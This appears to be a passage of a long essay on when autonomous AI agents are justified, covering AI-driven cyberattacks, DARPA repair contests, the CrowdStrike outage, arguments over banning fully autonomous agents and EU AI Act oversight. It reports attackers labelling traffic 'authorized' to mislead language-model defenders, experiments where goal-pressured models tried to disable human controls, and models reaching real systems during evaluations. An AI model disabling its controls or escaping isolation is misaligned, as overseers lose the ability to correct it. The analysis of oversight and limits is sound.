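| Isolate an infected machine | Seconds to hours | They may be too slow, or nobody may be on duty |
| Find out how an intruder got in | Hours | There are too few analysts |
| Repair the faulty software and install the repair | Days | Writing, testing and installing take staff time |

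In a *flood*, attackers send so much traffic that a service stops responding. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, blocked a flood of 7.3 terabits per second that lasted 45 seconds. An operator would still have been reading the alarm when the flood ended, so employing more operators would not make human supervision fast enough.

Investigation is limited instead by a shortage of people. If a company's detection software raises about 700 alarms a week and an analyst needs 20 minutes for each, investigating them all takes about 233 hours, enough work for six analysts. With three, the company would leave half its alarms unexamined. It could fix this by hiring more, so supervision is expensive rather than too slow.

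Isolating a machine, like putting a spacecraft into safe mode, can give people time to study the problem, because an intruder can do no further harm through that machine. Isolation fails if the intruder has already moved to another machine or copied the data.

### The attacks of 2026

Intruders often start spreading through a network in far less time than an office is closed overnight. The security company CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. Its average for criminal groups fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs 20 minutes to understand an alarm must start within 9 minutes, at any hour, to beat the average intruder, and cannot beat the fastest.

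AI lets less skilled attackers work at such speed. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use software, originally meant for authorised security tests, in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion.

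Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that AI attack tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and produced so much traffic that they were easy to detect. It judged that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, though it warned that later tools might be stealthier.

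ARTEX is the best-known of these tools. Some intrusions with it reached privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). A company with round-the-clock staff could still intervene in that time, but many organisations have nobody watching at night.

On December 5 the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI.) The FBI said that campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations worldwide, including governments and police forces. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

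The FBI's advice depends on how quickly a decision must be made. The bureau recommends that basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating systems, run automatically and that staff review the response afterwards, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. It recommends that a person approve payments. Most payments can wait for a signature, and an organisation can reconnect a machine within minutes but may never recover money it has sent to a thief.

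### Machines that repair software

Repairing software takes longest, but it removes the weakness that an attacker needs. DARPA has run two competitions to find out how much of this work machines can do alone.

In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computers played against one another without human help. Each had to protect its own copies of the same programs and find flaws in its rivals' copies. In each of 96 rounds, the score for a program was the product of three factors:

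score = availability × security × evaluation

*Availability* ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program ran slowly or stopped working properly. *Security* was 2 if no rival had demonstrated a flaw in the program, and 1 otherwise. *Evaluation* ranged from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals whose copies the machine could break into.

Installing a repair took a program offline for one round, so its availability for that round was 0. If rivals were exploiting the flaw in every round, the repair doubled all later scores, which soon made up for the loss. If nobody had found the flaw, the machine lost a round and gained nothing. The competitors therefore had to decide whether to repair a program as well as how, much like the owner of a busy server.

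Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize with about 270,000 points, against 262,000 for the runner-up, even though a fault stopped it from working properly about halfway through. It then finished last in a contest against human teams. The machines had also competed in a simplified setting, where programs written for the event ran on an operating system with only seven basic functions.

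The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with conventional testing tools, and nobody could help them during the scored run. A correct repair was worth up to 6 points and finding a flaw up to 2, and both lost value with time. The organisers then multiplied the total by

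1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were correct. This penalty was mild. A team that was wrong half the time kept about 94 percent of its points, whereas a company that installed wrong repairs half the time would soon have no working systems.

Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won $4 million with about 393 points. Trail of Bits scored 219, Theori scored 211, and the other four teams scored between 10 and 154. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and proposed repairs for 11 of those. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

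These results show that software can now do much of the technical work in under an hour, but someone still has to accept the repair. Owners then have to install it, which can take far longer. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, notes that in the Code Red outbreak it took sixteen days to rid most machines of the flaw, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

Large projects can handle many repairs. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Many smaller projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to reproduce each flaw and check that the repair breaks nothing. They need help with this work more than they need software that installs repairs without asking them.

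### When the defence does the damage

Automatic defences can block harmless users. Blocking an internet address stops all traffic from it, so a false detection cuts off a healthy machine. A correct list of attackers' addresses also goes out of date. The FBI published addresses that recent attackers had used, but warned organisations to check them before blocking any, because cloud companies may since have assigned them to harmless customers.

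The threshold for stopping a spacecraft's work, F / (F + M), also applies here, with F as the cost of isolating a healthy machine and M as the extra cost of ignoring a real intrusion. Suppose one of the company's 700 weekly alarms is real, a probability of about 0.14 percent. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, and ignoring a real intrusion costs an extra $100,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent, so automatic isolation is just worthwhile. If isolating the company's payment server by mistake costs $50,000, the threshold for that server is 33 percent, so a person should look first.

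The most damaging failure of a defensive system began with a routine update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which watches for attacks from inside the core of the Windows operating system. An error there can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon new descriptions of suspicious behaviour because attackers keep changing their methods.

On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike update told the company's security software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. A bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check updates had let the file through. Earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it.

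CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

The file had gone to all customers at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of them and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. This delays protection for most customers, which is acceptable against a slow intruder but not against a worm like Slammer.

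### An opponent who adapts

The best argument for a broadly capable defender is that attackers learn how fixed defences work. A filter that recognises a worm's pattern works only until someone writes a worm that changes its pattern with each copy. Defenders would then have to block machines one by one, and for a worm like Code Red they would have 20 minutes to respond instead of two hours.

AI-assisted attackers adapt within a single intrusion. According to the FBI, their tools quickly modify requests that fail and use new passwords as soon as they find them. People cannot write a new rule for each change in the minutes available, so a defensive system may need to understand an unfamiliar situation and act on it before anyone can help. Network defence therefore comes closer to justifying a general-purpose agent than a distant spacecraft does, because a spacecraft can usually wait when it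 meets something new.

The actions that must be fast can be standard ones. An intruder can get in by thousands of routes but still needs a working account and a connection to do more harm. Disabling the account or isolating the machine stops the intruder whichever route was used. Broad reasoning is most useful for noticing that something is wrong and working out what happened. A system can do both by reading records and reporting to an analyst, without any power to change the network.

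The attacks of 2026 also depended on known weaknesses, so there is less reason to think that defenders already need an agent that can improvise. That will change if stealthier tools appear, because a fixed detector may miss them. Defenders could then let a general model trigger isolation, provided that other software limits how often it does so and undoes each action unless a person confirms it.

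Suppose a network-defence model is allowed to isolate at most 20 laptops at a time, and each isolation ends after an hour unless an analyst extends it. If each isolated laptop costs $100 an hour, the model's worst mistake costs $2,000 an hour. If it could isolate 10,000 laptops at once, its worst mistake could cost $1 million an hour. The limit also reduces the damage attackers can do by provoking the model into shutting down healthy machines.

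The drawback of the limit is that a worm as fast as Slammer would infect more than 20 machines within 40 seconds. Defenders need a separate rule for worms this fast, such as an automatic filter on a little-used port. A narrow program can apply such a rule, because a sudden flood of identical messages is easy to recognise.

Text can mislead a language model used for network defence. The FBI reports that attackers label their traffic with words such as "authorized". A program that counts requests would ignore the label, but a language model might treat the traffic as legitimate. Separate software, rather than instructions to the model, therefore has to enforce limits on what the model can do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer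 of 2026.

In experiments, AI defenders succeeded much less often when they also had to keep services running. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. The agents repaired flaws in 54 percent of their attempts at defence and broke in during 28 percent of their attacks. The defenders' apparent advantage disappeared under stricter definitions of success. Their success rate fell to 24 percent when they also had to keep the service working, and to 15 percent when they had to prevent every intrusion as well.

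The Government Cyber Coordination Centre has since tested the most advanced models in cyber defence across the public sector, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The NCSC also plans a national system called Cyber Shield, whose agents would find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The NCSC argues that attackers can already find weaknesses in minutes rather than weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reported that some of the agents might act without human intervention.

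The agency is still cautious about relying on them. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers, as Martin reports in the same article. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender rarely knows for certain that an action worked, and a mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon thought agentic defence was not yet ready to be relied on.

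The NCSC proposes judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop for an hour does well on all five criteria, but changing the software that every computer in a company needs to start does badly on most, even if the change is a security fix. International guidance that the NCSC co-wrote advises organisations to start small and give agents only low-risk tasks, according to New Business.

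Cyber Shield would need to coordinate agents across the country while leaving them under the control of individual organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. That arrangement could limit the damage from a mistake, but only if each organisation can refuse or delay an instruction. If every agent acts on a shared warning at once, one false warning could disconnect thousands of healthy networks within seconds.

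## The dispute over general-purpose agents

The NCSC's caution about defensive agents is part of a broader dispute over machines that choose how to reach a goal without supervision. Some researchers would ban such systems, while others want them aboard spacecraft that will face unforeseen conditions. Critics of both positions argue that full autonomy is a myth. Some engineers let a general model propose actions that simpler, well-checked software can block.

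### Banning full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users hand more control to a system. They sort AI agents into five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What each path does |
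| Tool call | Which function to run, with what inputs | Which functions exist |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, unless limits outside the system hold |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" would ban only the top level of autonomy, at which a system writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people have set. The paper uses descriptions of AI agents from product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to judge how 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, fare as autonomy rises. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although its appendix lists one, the complete automation of complex processes, which an unsupervised probe would need.

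This definition depends on what a system can do, not on whether anyone is watching it. Voyager 1 has no live supervision, but it would not count as fully autonomous because it only runs responses that engineers wrote. An assistant that writes and runs programs on an office computer might count even while its user watches, depending on its constraints.

Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss settings without live supervision. They come closest when they mention robots that defuse bombs or work in places too dangerous for people, but operators can usually see and control such robots. They also insist that people need access to an agent's surroundings so that they can say "no" to it, but nobody has such access under an ice shelf. In their main historical example, from 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles flying towards North America, and people had time to expose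 the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for human judgement when minutes are available, but not much evidence about a decision due within a second.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a different threshold, calling a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives and works without "responsible human oversight". Their twelve arguments against such systems include a possible threat to human survival, biases learned from human data, job losses and blind trust in machines. They also cite experiments in which leading models, strongly pushed towards a goal, tried to disable the controls people placed on them. They reject any time limit on their position because some of the arguments would hold however far the technology advances.

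Their only mention of space is NASA's definition of autonomy, and they do not discuss systems that people cannot reach in time. Whether their ban covers a probe depends on what counts as oversight, which they leave developers in each field to define. A space agency could argue that approving the software before launch and studying the probe's reports afterwards is responsible oversight. That would be weak protection against a system that changes its objectives during the flight, the danger they put first.

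They also respond to the objection that people slow AI down, arguing that removing people from the work makes them redundant and deprives them of a sense of contributing. This is a reason to keep people in workplaces, but it does not apply to a system at Alpha Centauri, which would displace no workers.

### Unknown places and prepared responses

Advocates of broad onboard intelligence argue that prepared responses fail in unknown surroundings. Amini and colleagues, for example, expect telescopes to find more objects like 'Oumuamua and Borisov, which came from outside the solar system. A spacecraft sent to one would pass it at high speed, and navigation from Earth might not be accurate enough for the mission to work.

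Even so, Amini and colleagues ask for a set of specified functions, such as navigation, mapping, fault recovery and measurement analysis, with software to coordinate them. Mission teams would still set the goals. Amini and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of these functions more to institutional caution than to technical limits.

Hein and Baxter argue that a system trained on familiar worlds would fail at an unfamiliar star. They still think existing techniques such as image recognition could run their Explorer, the probe type that follows a scientific plan written before launch. Ono and colleagues propose the craft closest to a general-purpose agent, an adaptable one that would form its own hypotheses and change its own configuration.

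### Full autonomy as a myth

Mindell (2015), in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, rejects the idea that machines progress from direct control to remote control and then to full autonomy. Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT who has also built deep-sea robots, opens the book with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The automated system could have kept flying the aircraft, but it was programmed to hand control to the pilots when it lost airspeed data. The surprised pilots lost control, and everyone on board died.

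Two years later, underwater robots found the wreck. No pilot steered them, but engineers on a ship planned each search, read the sonar images and recognised the debris after five days. The engineers then sent the robots back to photograph it. Mindell concludes that designers' choices shape a machine's behaviour long after the machine is finished, and that every useful machine has a "wrapper of human control". *Our Robots, Ourselves* argues that the better questions are where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when.

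*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two meanings of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. People trust a machine too much when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and they waste its abilities when they give it less, as the paper says NASA did by closely managing its early Mars rovers. Self-sufficiency always depends on the situation. A thermostat manages well in a house, but few would expect it to work outdoors in Antarctica.

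A 2013 paper calls full autonomy "barely possible" but accepts that unsupervised activity is sometimes necessary. It also predicts that even the best machines will remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, a prediction that general-purpose models have since weakened.

In *Robots and us* (MIT News, 2015), Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its staff can still send guidance to a car when its software can't determine what to do, which fits Mindell's broader claim that state-of-the-art vehicles have a person somewhere in the network.

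The broader claim does not settle the dispute, because people wrote the software of every machine, including any general-purpose agent. The important difference between machines is how much those people's decisions determine the machine's later behaviour. The engineers who set a relay know when it will open the breaker, but the developers of a language model, who choose its training data and methods, cannot tell from those choices what it will do in a new situation. Mindell argues that even unpredictable software stays within limits its creators imposed, but for an agent that writes its own code this is true only if something enforces the limits.

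Human operators cannot always collaborate with a machine while it works. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, Mindell describes the ideal as autonomy that varies from moment to moment under a human operator. An operator cannot vary the autonomy of a vehicle 50 kilometres inside an ice cavity, so the team has to set it before the dive.

*Much Ado About Autonomy*, a 2026 essay, applies the myth argument to today's AI agents, on the grounds that only a person can define the goal, the measure of success and the boundaries. But even when a user sets the goal, an agent can choose a harmful way to reach it.

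### A general model within verified limits

Some engineers let a language model propose a spacecraft's actions but carry out only those that meet fixed conditions. They accept that nobody can verify the model itself, so they verify the software that enforces the conditions.

This view is closer to the ban Mitchell and colleagues propose than their paper's title suggests. A model that can only choose among functions written by engineers is a multi-step agent on their scale, one level below the agents they would ban. They also call for methods to verify that agents stay within set limits and cannot override them.

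They also give two reasons for doubting such limits. First, an agent might find a way around a guardrail, or the guardrail's wording might cause a new problem. Second, actions that are safe one at a time can do harm together. A lander's arm might have permission to clean itself on the ice and to collect a sample, yet doing both at the same spot would contaminate the evidence. Software that checks each action separately would allow both. Engineers can add a rule for that pair, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With 10 permitted actions there are 100 sequences of two and 100,000 of five.

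Limits on outcomes are safer than limits on single actions. For example, a minimum energy reserve for a lander works for any sequence of actions, as long as the sensors measure the reserve correctly. Contamination is harder to limit this way because the lander may have no sensor that detects it.

### From "nobody can supervise it" to "make it general"

Arguments for general-purpose agents in remote places often move quickly from the lack of live supervision to the need for broad intelligence. Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

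1. The action cannot wait for a person.
2. The system has no safe state in which it could wait.
3. Nobody can list beforehand the situations it will meet.
4. A general-purpose agent would do better in those situations than a narrow system.
5. The agent's errors would harm few people.

A lack of live supervision shows at most that the action cannot wait, and only when supervision is impossible or too slow. Further argument is needed to conclude that the system should carry a general-purpose agent.

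All five premises also have to hold for the same decision. Dragonfly will have to keep its balance in flight on Titan without help from Earth, but its designers know what balance requires. Nobody can say in advance which crater will be most interesting, but that choice can wait until the craft is on the ground. Combining the urgency of flying with the unpredictability of choosing a crater doesn't show that either task needs a general-purpose agent.

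To show that an action cannot wait for human supervision, engineers need to compare its decision deadline with the time supervision takes, excluding delays that another relay satellite or a night shift would remove. If supervision could meet the deadline without those delays, it is possible but expensive.

To show that a system has no safe state, engineers must estimate how long it can survive on its own, given its power, temperature and orientation. They must base the estimate on tests under bad conditions as well as on the design, since MAVEN had a safe mode but was spinning too fast to recharge. They should also specify what they want to keep safe, since a craft that pauses during a flyby may survive but miss its measurements.

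Engineers can prepare the right response to a problem without foreseeing its cause, so it is easy to overstate the claim that nobody can list the situations an autonomous system will face. Nobody foresaw the sensor error that destroyed the Schiaparelli Mars lander, but a check for heights below ground would have caught it. Advocates of general-purpose agents therefore need examples that required a new response. Engineers designing a craft to chase an interstellar object would not know the object's shape, but before launch they could still specify the tasks of finding, following and photographing it.

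Records of past faults can help to estimate how often something new will happen. By a rule known as the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is roughly

n₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and n₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If engineers have recorded 500 faults and 15 kinds appeared only once, about 3 percent of future faults will be new. The estimate assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. A first visit to an unexplored moon has no such record, so the advocates' case is most plausible there and also hardest to test.

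To show that a general agent does better than a good narrow system, testers should run both on the same situations, which neither development team has seen. The narrow system should have a monitor and a sensible fallback, since engineers would not fly it without them. Both wrong actions and missed opportunities should count against a system. If the success rates were 60 and 80 percent, the test would need about 80 situations per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The ten spacecraft faults that de Curtò and colleagues used are far too few.

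Any comparison between a general-purpose model and a narrow system must run both on the spacecraft's own computer. Lin and colleagues report that processors in orbit can deliver up to 100,000 times less computing power than servers at the edge of networks on Earth. A large model in a data centre may easily beat the narrow system even if the small model that fits on the spacecraft does not.

Greater freedom can also make a system worse. Hein and Baxter imagine a probe that builds itself a larger telescope. The telescope shifts the probe's centre of mass, so the probe uses more fuel to steer and its mission ends sooner. A test that measured only picture quality would not detect this.

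A claim that an agent's errors would harm few people needs evidence about everything the agent can reach, including people, other machines and networks. A rover on Mars can damage itself, and it might contaminate a place where scientists hope to find life. A satellite near Earth can collide with others and scatter debris that endangers crews. The claim is also doubtful for the two of Hein and Baxter's probes that would prepare a home for people or contact an extraterrestrial intelligence.

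### Carrying the exception into offices

Contracts can wait for a person to review them, so a company can't justify leaving an unsupervised agent to manage them by pointing out that a space agency may send one to Neptune. Supervision in an office is usually possible, though costly, and the company could pay for it.

High cost can still be a good reason to supervise less, but the company needs figures from the office to support it, since the signal delay to Neptune doesn't affect what review costs or saves there. Suppose a reviewer costs $20 per contract, the program makes a serious error in 2 percent of contracts, each error costs $5,000, and the reviewer catches half of them. Review then saves an average of $50 per contract, which is more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, review saves only $12.50, and the company would do better to check a sample.

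The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. An agency that loses a probe bears most of it, as the owners of Autosub2 did, but when a company skips a review, it saves the $20 while a client or an employee may bear part of the $5,000.

Savings may also be smaller than expected. Bradshaw and colleagues name reducing staff as a primary reason for pursuing full autonomy, and point to a US Navy programme intended to run large ships with smaller crews. They argue that automation changes people's work more than it removes it, since someone has to set goals, follow progress and recover from errors. They also cite a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace.

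*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one set of tools and one environment, and developers would have to renew it if either changed. Approval to run a space probe, even with a good record there, would therefore not cover the same model once someone connected it to a payroll system.

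The essay also includes a way to measure how much help an agent needs. Testers first run the agent alone, then let a person approve its actions, advise it or share the work, until it reaches the required success rate. Offices suit these tests because a person is available to help. Engineers could use the results to judge whether a model might ever be ready to work where nobody can help.

A stronger argument for carrying the exception over is that if agents make thousands of decisions an hour, people cannot read them all, and costly supervision starts to look too slow. But the company chose that pace and can reduce it, unless someone else sets the deadline, as an adapting attacker does in a computer network. Even then, the company needs to act fast only against the attack and can delay its contracts.

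### Whom a distant probe could harm

Mitchell and colleagues base their proposed ban on risks to people, and few of those risks apply to a probe near Neptune. It cannot invade anyone's privacy, spread false news or encourage a lonely user to depend on it. Its mistakes could lose the mission, which is a reason for caution with public money but a much weaker reason for a ban.

However, the title of their paper opposes *developing* such agents, and development would take place on Earth. Engineers would spend years testing a system that writes and runs its own code, probably on computers connected to others. They could isolate it, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says that carefully developing the most autonomous agents may be justified in a closed environment. But models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, so isolation can fail.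 Someone could also steal the finished software or connect it to an office network, where every risk that Mitchell and colleagues list would apply.

The extra risk from developing a general-purpose agent for a space probe depends on what other developers are doing. If companies already build agents that write and run their own code, testing one more for a space mission adds little danger. If a ban had stopped them, the space programme would be the main reason such a system existed, and exempting the programme could undo much of the ban. An agency could reduce the risk by training an agent only on the probe, its instruments and its destination, but the agent would lose some of the breadth that made a general one attractive.

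The probe itself could still pose some danger despite its distance. Hein and Baxter allow that one type might build copies of itself to explore other stars. If an error spread among the copies, people could not recall them, so the harm might extend far beyond one lost mission.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", but European law does not ban full autonomy as such. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to ignore or override the system's output and stop it safely.

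The article has no separate rule for systems that nobody can watch live, but in practice its wording affects some of them differently from others. A system that acts in milliseconds is in use for years, and between events people can inspect its records, change its limits or switch it off. Its provider could plausibly argue that this is effective oversight. That is much harder to argue for a system that nobody can reach at any point while it is in use, especially if it has no safe state. If supervision is possible but expensive, the owner still has a duty to provide it.

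Article 14 does not cover most of the systems in the dispute over remote autonomy. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit decisions and safety components in electricity supply, but not space probes. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A conventional relay that applies fixed rules probably does not count as AI under the Act. Article 14 therefore matters most in offices and public services, where live supervision is usually possible.

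These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the deadline for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mostly delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems and did not fix them. Until the new deadline, an employer whose recruitment software runs without human oversight is not in breach of Article 14.
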